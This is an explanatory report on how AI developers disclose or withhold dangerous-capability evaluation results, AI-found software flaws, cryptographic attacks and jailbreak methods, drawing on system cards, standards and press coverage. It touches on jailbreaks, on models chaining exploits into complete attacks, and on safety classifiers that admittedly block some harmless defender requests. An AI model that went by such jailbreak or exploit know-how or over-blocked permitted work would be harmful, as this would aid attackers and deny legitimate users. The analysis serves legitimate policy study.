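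The trusted networks consist of government agencies, selected researchers, key vendors, other AI developers and organizations that help them share information. They would receive fully specified threat models (detailed accounts of who might cause harm and how), in-depth methods, detailed analysis of the results, and details of "model enhancements", such as the scaffolding or extra training that evaluators use to draw out a model's abilities. Rival companies belong to these networks, so trade secrecy can't be the main reason for this tier, although the Forum does mention proprietary benchmarks. The public loses most on uplift studies, which measure uplift most directly, because the Forum would keep their detailed methods within the networks or entirely private.

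The private tier covers a model's specific vulnerabilities, the training data that made it better at biology benchmarks, and private test datasets. Only those who need this information to make a decision should get it, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency. The Forum cites misuse, commercial interests and attention hazards together as reasons to keep training data private, but suggests that a company could announce what it left out of that data, such as virology.

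### Alarming results and thinner reports

The Forum marks eight of the eighteen items with an asterisk, which means that the audience may depend on the result.

| Item | Default audience | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Public | The result could help someone significantly increase biological risk, and the model is not yet public |
| Example tasks | Public | The task contains hazardous information |
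| Analysis methods | Public | The details specify abilities useful for misuse, or point to a flaw that nobody has fixed |
| Main findings | Public | The finding confirms a specific new threat or an exploitable flaw |
| Full threat models | Trusted networks | The possible harm is very large, in which case they stay mostly private |
| Detailed analysis | Trusted networks | The hazards are low enough for a public summary |
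| Model enhancements | Trusted networks | General principles or hours of effort may be public, and finer details may be private |
| Specific vulnerabilities | Private | The developer fixes the flaw, or a set period such as 12 months passes |

According to two footnotes, evaluators may also leave out the exact branch of biology or describe the participants only vaguely, depending on the results.

The public may learn less about a result the more worrying it is. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the Frontier Model Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Each omission is reasonable by itself, since a method that works is more useful to an attacker than one that fails. But together the omissions mean that the public sees the most detail about models that scored poorly on the evaluations, and outsiders would have the most trouble checking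 the results that lead a company to restrict a model or a government to intervene.

Leaving details out of a report can also reveal that a model is dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of a company's 100 models cross a danger threshold. The company omits sample tasks for 8 of those 10 and, because it wants to reuse the questions, for 9 of the other 90. Of the 17 models without sample tasks, 8 are dangerous, so a reader who notices the omission should raise the estimated chance of danger from 10 to about 47 percent. The company could remove this signal by never publishing sample tasks, but it would then have to withhold them for all 90 safe models too.

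Some experts the Forum consulted argue that a company should disclose more in every category when it makes an "inability safety claim", a claim that its model lacks some dangerous ability. If the ability really is absent, the results are of little use to an attacker, and outsiders need the details to judge whether the test was good enough to find it. Outside scrutiny also matters because a company that wrongly decides its model is harmless may release it without the safeguards it needs, which is worse than adding unnecessary safeguards to a model wrongly judged dangerous.

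This is a good argument for publishing results and methods of analysis, but a weaker one for publishing test questions, because an expert's answer about growing a dangerous virus is just as useful to an attacker when the model got the question wrong. A technique for drawing out hidden abilities may also fail on the current model but work on the next one. The argument doesn't cover a company that admits its model has the dangerous ability but says its safeguards are sufficient. Readers then need evidence about the safeguards, and that evidence can be hazardous for other reasons.

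### What the STREAM standard requires

The Forum's tiers set out who may see a detail, but do not give readers a way to grade a finished report. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025 after consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, provides a checklist for this. Version 1 covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. It grades only the reporting, so a company could meet the standard in full with a badly designed test, as long as the report gave readers enough information to see the flaws.

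There are 28 criteria in six groups:

- Threat relevance: which threat the test addresses, which scores would suggest that the ability is present or absent, and a sample question with an answer.
- Construction and grading: the number and format of the questions, how the test's makers wrote and checked the grading criteria, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed.
- Elicitation, the work of getting the model's best performance: the exact version, the safeguards switched on, and the techniques used.
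- Performance: typical scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline: how people did on the same test, or why a human comparison would not make sense.
- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, the evidence that would have overturned it, predictions about the near future, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements.

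Some criteria are alternatives, depending for example on whether people or a model graded the answers, so about 23 apply to any one test. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting its fuller version. The information must appear in the report itself, so a company gets no credit for human scores published only in the benchmark's own paper.

Many of these details contain no biology. In one hypothetical example, the evaluators register a 60 percent threshold for a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting with an outside party before testing. A model that scores below the threshold does worse than science undergraduates, which the evaluators treat as strong evidence that it lacks expert skill. A higher score is only weak evidence that it has the skill, so more testing is needed. Readers can use these rules to interpret the score, and the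 rules reveal nothing about any pathogen.

The standard does not require companies to publish hazardous material. A company can omit a sensitive detail and still earn credit if it shows that detail to an independent party and prints an attestation from that party in the report. For sample questions, redaction may be enough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* illustrates this with another invented item, paraphrased here with its redactions in place:

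| Part of the item | What a reader sees |
|---|---|
| Task | Write a protocol that uses genetic modification to enhance the (redacted) characteristics of a (redacted) pathogen |
| Required contents | Genetic targets, laboratory steps, safety measures and a way to verify the result |
| Assumed setting | A high-containment laboratory with standard equipment |
| High-scoring answer | A (redacted) change to a (redacted) gene cluster, four redacted protocol steps of about 600 words in all, and three redacted containment procedures of about 450 words |
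| Difficulty | 54th percentile of the test, with a typical level of technical detail |

Even with every dangerous word removed, the reader can see that the test requires a long plan rather than a remembered fact, and that an answer needs hundreds of words of procedure to score well. But only someone with access to the unredacted version could check whether the high-scoring answer would work.

### Three system cards from spring 2025

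Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all worked on the standard, then applied it to cards published before it existed in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They chose the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no card for their main model, or too little about these tests to compare. Two of the researchers graded most tests separately before all three settled disagreements, and the companies could object before the grades became final.

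The team found that a report combining the best practice from all three cards would fully meet eight of the 23 criteria, partly meet another eight, and miss seven. No card's report on any single test came close to that.

| System card | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
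| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench, on biology research skills (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A virology test and a weapons-knowledge test (its joint best results) | 5 of 19 |

At least one company decided it could safely publish something on each of the 16 criteria. Hazard is therefore a doubtful excuse when another company omits the same kind of detail about a similar test. For example, all three cards reported some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory problems. Google gave the uncertainty of its scores but not the scores of human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

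The missing human scores made Gemini 2.5 Pro look less alarming than it was. Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, the model beat experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison on the virology test favored the model, because the human experts had taken a harder version. Including these published scores would have given attackers nothing new.

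OpenAI's card had a subtler gap, because it reported virology test scores only from an easier format than the one recommended by SecureBio, the organization behind the test. OpenAI had the model pick one correct answer from a list, while SecureBio recommends asking for every correct answer. With five options, someone guessing has a one in five chance of picking a single right answer but only a one in 31 chance of picking the right set. When SecureBio ran the harder version, o3 scored 44 percent and its predecessor o1 scored 35 percent. In OpenAI's card, both scored 59 percent, which made the newer model look no better at troubleshooting.

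The easier test may not have been able to distinguish two strong models. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out, so this was hardly concealment. Still, OpenAI could have added a sentence on how the format might limit the scores, so that readers wouldn't make too much of the tie. It had given a clear explanation of this kind for ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

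Anthropic's card included a private benchmark of 33 questions about biological weapons, described as testing knowledge of such weapons and of "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Reed and colleagues point out that this description leaves the results hard to interpret. Readers can't tell whether the questions call for facts or plans, or whether a correct answer needs fine technical detail or only a summary. Anthropic could probably have made this clear by publishing one redacted question.

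### Which omissions could a hazard explain?

No card gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusion. These were the most notable of the seven criteria that no card met. Developers could have withheld sample questions and elicitation details because they were hazardous, but that would not explain leaving out the conditions.

| Missing detail | Could it help an attacker? | Other likely reasons for omitting it |
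|---|---|---|
| Sample tasks and answers | Yes, if they include working methods or name a pathogen | Keeping the test usable |
| Elicitation techniques | Yes, if they get more dangerous help out of a model | Commercial value |
| Number of questions | No | Oversight or lack of time |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | No | Oversight, or a result that looks weaker |
| Agreement between graders | No | Nobody measured it, or it was low |
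| Human scores | Rarely | No suitable comparison, or an unwelcome one |
| Conditions that would overturn the conclusion | No | Wanting freedom to decide case by case |

Sample questions show that a real hazard may require little withholding. The Frontier Model Forum had placed them in the public tier in March 2025, before the three cards that included no sample questions appeared in April, May and June. OpenAI had already published redacted examples in a 2024 study of biological threats. Keeping the test usable does not explain the omission well either, because publishing one of 33 questions exposes about 3 percent of the test to future training data, and the company could drop that question afterward.

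Elicitation is a harder case because the details readers need might also help someone misuse the model. A good prompt or a well-built set of tools can raise a score substantially, so without these details readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak elicitation. Many of the Forum's experts wanted enhancements to be public, but too few agreed to put them in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that companies publish the hours of effort and the general approach. Reed and colleagues propose that companies report as much as they safely can and give the full details to an independent party, who could then publicly confirm that the elicitation was good.

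The other details in the table are mostly numbers about the test itself. Nobody can make a pathogen from the fact that a benchmark had 48 questions or that two graders agreed on 80 percent of the answers. Some of these details may be missing because nobody thought to include them, rather than for any of the three motives discussed so far. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that companies write these reports on aggressive commercial schedules, often with several teams and outside evaluators involved.

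Companies can also supply missing facts later. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and six days later revised the section on alignment (whether the model behaves as intended). Among other things, the revision clarified which alignment tests OpenAI had constructed after training. A company could add a biology benchmark's question count in the same way.

The conditions that would overturn a conclusion deserve more attention than the other numbers, because a company that doesn't state them can explain away almost any score. OpenAI already used "indicative thresholds" internally in 2025, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks. Reed and colleagues wanted companies to explain how results from individual benchmarks would combine to change the overall judgment. They accepted that a company may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole,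 so they asked only for an indicative set of results, which the company could revise as it learned more.

### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Reed and colleagues warned that three cards from one spring might not represent later practice, and Anthropic's practice has since changed considerably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, covers one model released under two names. Fable has stronger safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for vetted users.

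Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 against two thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to new weapons. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities and concluded, with some uncertainty, that it lacked CB-2 capabilities. The CB-2 conclusion is an inability claim, so it calls for the fuller disclosure under the argument that the Forum relays.

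| Test | What Anthropic published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | Scores of 0.81 and 0.87, against a threshold of 0.80 | The tasks themselves |
| Virology Capabilities Test | A score of 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221 | Sample questions |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | Success on all five criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens, and its rules for "low" and "high" concern | The pathogens and methods |
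| Expert red-teaming | The full rating scales and each expert's ratings | The scenarios and the model's answers |
| Designing RNA sequences | Time limits, computing budgets, eight attempts per model and a comparison with 57 people | The sequences and the objective |

This is much more than readers got in 2025 about uncertainty, repeated runs and elicitation, and it includes unflattering or awkward results. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a score of zero. Anthropic also reported that it had updated its version of the virology test so that models could use newer reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version but trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic considered these differences too small to matter, but readers could see that the order of the two models depended on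 the version, a kind of warning that OpenAI's o3 card had lacked.

The biology section still has no sample questions. It refers readers to earlier cards for descriptions of three older tests, which would not earn credit under a standard that requires everything in one document. One of these tests is the DNA screening test, which Anthropic plans to drop because its results may be weak evidence of whether a design would work in a living system.

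Anthropic gives few reasons for the omissions. It explains that the material in the RNA test and a related one is unpublished, which makes it confident that the model had not seen it in training, but this reason concerns the tests' validity rather than hazard. Anthropic probably withheld the red-team scenarios because experts judged those catastrophic plans largely feasible, though it doesn't give this reason in the biology section. When it discusses how much AI speeds up its own research, it does say that many of the measures are sensitive and that it redacted them from the public version of its August risk report. A similar sentence about the biology scenarios, with an attestation, would have told readers why they were withheld.

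### Harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks

Anthropic could describe one demanding test in detail, and name the pathogen, because it chose a task aimed at stopping a disease. Five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to make a crop resist an imaginary engineered pathogen. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

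In another test, the model had to predict which altered versions of a viral shell would assemble correctly. The viruses don't cause disease, and doctors use them to deliver gene therapy. Anthropic describes the computing limits and scoring in detail but has not published the sequences.

Harmless tasks let readers judge whether the test was difficult and fair, but they leave open how well the results apply to weapons work. A person who can plan a defense for a crop may still be unable to produce a pathogen, and the model might supply the skill they lack. Anthropic therefore calls the RNA and gene-therapy tests necessary but insufficient early indicators. The company can publish more about this evidence partly because it is less directly related to weapons.

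### How bad would a result have to be?

Anthropic publishes thresholds for its automated tests, but crossing one does not determine its overall conclusion. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the threshold on the gene-therapy test and the lower of two thresholds on the RNA test, yet Anthropic still concluded that it fell short of CB-2. Anthropic gave more weight to weaknesses that red-teaming revealed, such as a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgment and a tendency to present guesses as firm estimates.

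This may well be right, since a short test of sequence design can't show whether someone could complete a long weapons project. But the decision then depends on expert judgments about conversations that outsiders can't read, instead of on numbers they can check. The closest thing to a condition for overturning the conclusion is the top rating on the uplift scale, which is for insights comparable to those of a "world-leading expert". No expert had yet given any model that rating, and Anthropic doesn't say how many such ratings would change its decision.

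Anthropic says it cannot be fully confident whether the model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, but it applies the matching protections anyway, so it has less reason to settle the question. In such cases, the company says, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is cautious, but as more models fall into this group, readers may get less analysis of exactly how dangerous they are. The effect resembles that of the Forum's results-dependent tiers, though it comes from where the company spends its effort rather than from secrecy.

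The same problem came up with the next version. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November 9 announcement, again describes one model with two levels of safeguards and invites organizations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the new system card, quotes results from a larger planning exercise with two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

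Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what number would have triggered it. He also doubted that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Readers know that 15 days was not enough, but not whether 30 would be, or whether a feasibility score of 5 would change the decision. Anthropic could answer both questions without revealing any biology.

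## How are cyber findings and cyber-capable models kept back?

Programmers can usually patch a software flaw, so whoever withholds its details can say when they will publish them. This is rarely possible for biological hazards. Security researchers based coordinated disclosure on this difference, and Anthropic adopted the practice when its models began finding thousands of flaws. But a model that finds flaws can also help someone exploit them, and Anthropic withheld a model in 2026 largely for that reason.

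### From discovery to publication

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that the company's models find in other people's software. The process usually goes like this:

1. A model flags a possible flaw, and a human security researcher checks that it is real.
2. Anthropic privately tells the maintainers, the people who look after the software. It discloses that an AI found the flaw and includes a suggested patch if it has one.
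3. The deadline starts to run. Maintainers have 90 days for flaws that Anthropic reports before January 1, 2027. After that they will have 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, with 14 more if they are making progress and ask for them.
4. The maintainers release a patch.
5. Anthropic waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

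If the maintainers don't reply within 15 days, Anthropic brings in an outside coordinator and publishes when the deadline expires. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, it aims for a seven-day deadline, presumably because withholding the details then mostly keeps the victims uninformed.

The wait in step 5 is needed because a patch reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new. AI makes this comparison more dangerous. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, can turn known flaws that many users have not yet patched into working attacks.

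Cutting the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 makes sense if attackers now rediscover flaws much sooner and maintainers can patch faster. If maintainers can't patch faster, publishing a flaw on day 30 helps every attacker who had not yet found it.

### When models find flaws faster than people fix them

In early work on the Firefox browser, Anthropic needed several people to validate and report the first flaw Claude found. By the time they filed the report, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Searching is also cheap. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The runs turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings.

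Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. As of November 2, 2026, it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 5,087 |
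| Patched | 629 |

About one in eight of the reported flaws had a patch. This understates how many will eventually be patched, because many reports were recent and patches take time. The larger backlog, shown higher in the table, is the almost 33,000 candidates that had not reached a maintainer at all. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck. Even some flaws that the firms had confirmed were unreported because nobody had the capacity to report them.

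Flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported stay secret indefinitely, because the disclosure deadline starts only when the company tells the maintainer. Anthropic also avoids sending one project a large batch without first agreeing on a pace. This is considerate toward maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, and flooding them would probably slow urgent repairs. But while a flaw waits in the queue, anyone with a comparable model could find it.

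Deadlines can also pass without publication. VulnCheck, which tracks software vulnerabilities, looked at the count about three weeks after it went online. Ten findings were past the 90-day limit and still unpublished, and another 168 would reach it within a month. If those ten flaws had no patch, publishing them would have helped attackers, but a deadline that the finder quietly ignores puts no pressure on the next maintainer. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that Google and Microsoft clashed in 2015 when Google held strictly to 90 days and disclosed a flaw. With thousands of flaws, finders will have to choose between publishing and waiting far more often.

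On June 25, 2026, the Linux Foundation and about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites. It gives important open-source projects a joint incident response team. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that Akrites will also use a single standard disclosure process. That could spare a small project from dealing with several AI companies separately.

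### Cyber results in system cards

Anthropic published a full system card for Mythos Preview in April even though it was not releasing the model to the public. The cyber section describes four main kinds of test.

| Test | Target | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35 puzzles from hacking competitions | Solved every puzzle in all 10 attempts |
| CyberGym | 1,507 tasks based on known flaws in real open-source projects | 0.83, against 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
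| Firefox 147 | 50 groups of crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine | Far more working exploits than earlier models |
| Private cyber ranges | Simulated networks with weak defenses | Completed a corporate network attack with an estimated expert time of over 10 hours, but failed on a simulated industrial system |

Anthropic could name Firefox because Mozilla, its maker, had fixed the flaws in the next version. It could also disclose the test's weaknesses. Nearly every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, so Anthropic reran the test without them, and the model still did better than its predecessors. The setup also lacked some of the browser's normal defenses, so a success there was not a complete attack on someone's computer. Carlini and colleagues give the count missing from the table. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Opus 4.6 had produced two in several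 hundred attempts.

Anthropic discloses less about the private ranges. It doesn't identify the outside testers, describe the networks in detail, or state the limit on how much text the model could process. It says performance was still improving when the model reached that limit, so the results are a lower bound. Anthropic doesn't explain the omissions, but the most likely reason is to keep the test usable. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own evaluation and also found the model a step up from earlier ones, as quoted in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

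The card's most important omission is detail about the real software flaws. On the day it published the card, Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and browser. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a critical blog post, points out that the card's cyber section contains no count of these flaws, severity breakdown, disclosure timeline or false-positive rate. Carlini and colleagues explained that giving details would be irresponsible because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched. They conceded that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify, and published digital fingerprints of the withheld documents for readers to check later.

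Their reason is a good one for withholding a flaw's location or an exploit that uses it, but it doesn't apply to totals and error rates, which are of almost no use to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues included some of these figures in their own post. For example, outside experts who reviewed 198 reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89 percent of the time. Anthropic's running count, which readers can filter by severity, now shows that about 94 percent of reviewed flaws were real. A system card could easily have included both figures.

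The problem will probably get worse as models improve. Mythos Preview did so well on the older tests that they could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model, so Anthropic turned to searching real software for flaws. Carlini and colleagues prefer this kind of evidence because a model can't have memorized a flaw that nobody knew about. But newly found flaws are also unpatched, so the company can't yet show the best evidence of what the model can do.

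A tally of results can show how far a model got without revealing how to repeat its attacks. In another test, Carlini and colleagues had models attack about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic's September 2026 card still included tests on these projects and on Firefox 147, alongside two newer tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

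### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was giving Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. By June about 150 organizations had received the model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

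Anthropic was most worried that the model could carry an attack through to the end. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that it could find complex flaws and combine them into complete attacks. Even Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask the model to look for serious flaws overnight and have a working exploit by morning. A general release would therefore have helped many people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

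Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. They compare the model to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. The danger is in the transition, when attackers might exploit old flaws before anyone repairs them. Giving defenders the model first is meant to shorten that period.

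Anthropic chose to withhold the model, and states in the card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to. It also rated the risk of catastrophe as low, so a reader who looked only at the formal risk categories would not have predicted the restriction.

At first, Glasswing withheld findings as well as the model, and partners had to keep what they learned inside the program. Tech Brew quotes an Anthropic spokeswoman as saying that the partners had requested this. Financial regulators privately pressed for wider sharing, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Anthropic changed the terms in May. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that partners could then share findings, tools and code with regulators, maintainers and the public if they followed responsible disclosure norms.

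### Defenders who were left out

Restricting the model to chosen defenders leaves all the others without it. Virtual Uncle's *Anthropic Just Loosened the Mythos NDA. The Asymmetry Got Worse, Not Better* (2026), a newsletter for general readers, objects in its title even to the looser terms. A plausible argument for this objection is that when a partner publishes a finding, attackers and small organizations both learn of it, but only those with the model can use it to check their own systems for similar flaws. This gives the biggest advantage to companies that were already well defended.

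Anthropic's choice of partners addresses part of this. A hospital that runs Windows benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, even if the hospital never uses the model, and open-source maintainers could apply for access separately. Giving the model to the people who write the patches is probably the fastest way to protect everyone who uses widely shared software. It does much less for the hospital's own software, old equipment or reused passwords. The simulated networks in the system card had outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which an upstream patch often can't fix.

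After the free credits, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A bank can afford that, but it is a serious expense for a volunteer project.

### Fable for everyone, Mythos for vetted users

Nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic split a model into Fable and Mythos versions for the first time. It initially offered Claude Mythos 5 only to Glasswing partners. Fable's safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about cyberattacks, or about most biology and chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic suspended both models later in June after the US government imposed export controls over a jailbreak. Both had returned by July 1 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and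 Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

This arrangement withholds much less than Glasswing did. Anthropic said the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and in the rest, users got the full model for writing, research and most programming. But it admitted that it had set the classifiers cautiously and they would block some harmless requests. A large share of those requests come from defenders, because someone checking their own network asks many of the same questions as someone attacking it.

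Anthropic restricted Fable for reasons besides hazard. It blocked attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers, only partly because such copies might lack safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the June system card, describes another safeguard, against using the model to develop frontier AI, and suggests that both safety and competition motivated it. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic had planned to alter such requests without telling the user, but it dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after an outcry. Hidden changes would have given users a worse answer and no reason to doubt it, so they would not have known to appeal or go elsewhere.

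Access widened in October, when Anthropic opened a three-tier program that security professionals can apply to and moved the Glasswing partners into one of the tiers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what Glasswing participants were due to pay. The objection about unequal access is weaker than it was in April, but an organization still needs someone who can apply, qualify and interpret the results.

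### HAWK: a case of full publication

Anthropic made the opposite choice with an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was designed to withstand future quantum computers and was a candidate in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. It had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not a specialist in the field, then found a much faster attack in 60 hours for about $100,000.

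Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected work falls from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the keys would restore the intended security, but small keys were one of HAWK's attractions.

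Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of its findings to US government and industry partners. On July 28 it published everything, including a paper and code that demonstrates the attack, and notified NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) treated the result as a sign both of AI's promise and of how hard it is to secure communications for the future.

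Publishing the attack was safe mainly because nobody was using HAWK. The monthly harm in the earlier calculation was therefore zero, and secrecy could not have reduced it. NIST could also remove the risk completely, with little effort, by not adopting the scheme. Because the attack works only on HAWK, publishing it did not endanger related schemes that people do use. Keeping it secret could have let a weak scheme become a standard.

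Publication also let others check the work. Anthropic could run the HAWK attack from start to finish to confirm that it worked. On the same day it published a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. That attack is far too slow to run, and two researchers needed almost a month to become confident that it was correct. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), judged the two results very different in quality, an assessment that experts can make only when they have the papers.

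Publishing carried some risk. It showed that a model can find weaknesses in encryption that experts had missed, and roughly what that costs, which may encourage people to try it on systems in use. Anthropic asks what researchers should do if a model breaks a deployed scheme, and leaves the answer to academia, government and industry. Such a break would be much harder to handle than an ordinary software flaw. If browsers and banks had already been using HAWK, fixing the problem would have meant replacing it in every one of them, and a 30-day deadline for coordinated disclosure would have been far too short.

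### The federal clearinghouse

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 2, gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", a central body to handle flaws that AI finds. The Secretary was to consult the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The order doesn't make safety tests mandatory either, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

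The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that participants don't duplicate or disrupt each other's scanning. It also finds and validates flaws itself, decides which repairs come first, and helps distribute the patches. If three companies' models found the same flaw in a program that runs water pumps, the maintainer might get three reports with different deadlines without this coordination. A clearinghouse could merge the reports, put the repair ahead of less urgent ones, and tell the water companies when the patch is ready.

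This addresses the right bottlenecks, since Anthropic's backlog is in validation and repair. The order is less clear about who will do the additional work. It tells officials to look for grant money for applicants who develop AI tools to detect flaws, but offers nothing similar for the maintainers who must fix them. A separate clause responds to the complaint about unequal access by directing the government to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate.

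The order also sets no deadline for telling a maintainer about a flaw and no rule on when the public should learn of it. These omissions matter because the NSA is involved. The agency helps defend American networks but also gathers intelligence from foreign ones, and an unpatched flaw can be worth keeping secret for that intelligence work.

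## When do researchers keep jailbreak methods secret?

Someone who discovers a jailbreak can report it to the company, as with a software flaw, and the company can try to fix it. But a jailbreak is often just text that an unskilled person can paste into a chat window, and the weakness behind it may have no complete fix. Jailbreak researchers have borrowed disclosure customs from computer security, where a patch is expected, but they can't count on getting one.

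### From full publication to silence

A researcher who finds a working jailbreak can publish everything, including the prompts, the code and the model's answers, or describe the class of attack and how often it works but withhold the prompts. The researcher can also share the prompts only with vetted colleagues, report them privately to the developer, or tell nobody. Some of these options work well together. For example, a team could send its prompts to the developer and publish a general description three months later.

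*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most widely used tests of jailbreak resistance publish their prompts and scoring tools. One of them, JailbreakBench, requires anyone who submits an attack to make their materials public.

Individual papers are less consistent. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against language software and defenses for it. It classed 36 percent as "functionally closed-source", and found some broken links and empty repositories when searching for code. About half the papers didn't discuss ethics at all. So when a paper's code is missing, the researchers may have judged it hazardous, or they may never have got round to posting it.

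Nobody can know how many researchers find a jailbreak method and tell no one about it. Hall and colleagues note that unclear and inconsistent company policies leave AI researchers at risk, which gives cautious researchers some reason to stay quiet.

### Naming the attack but keeping the prompts

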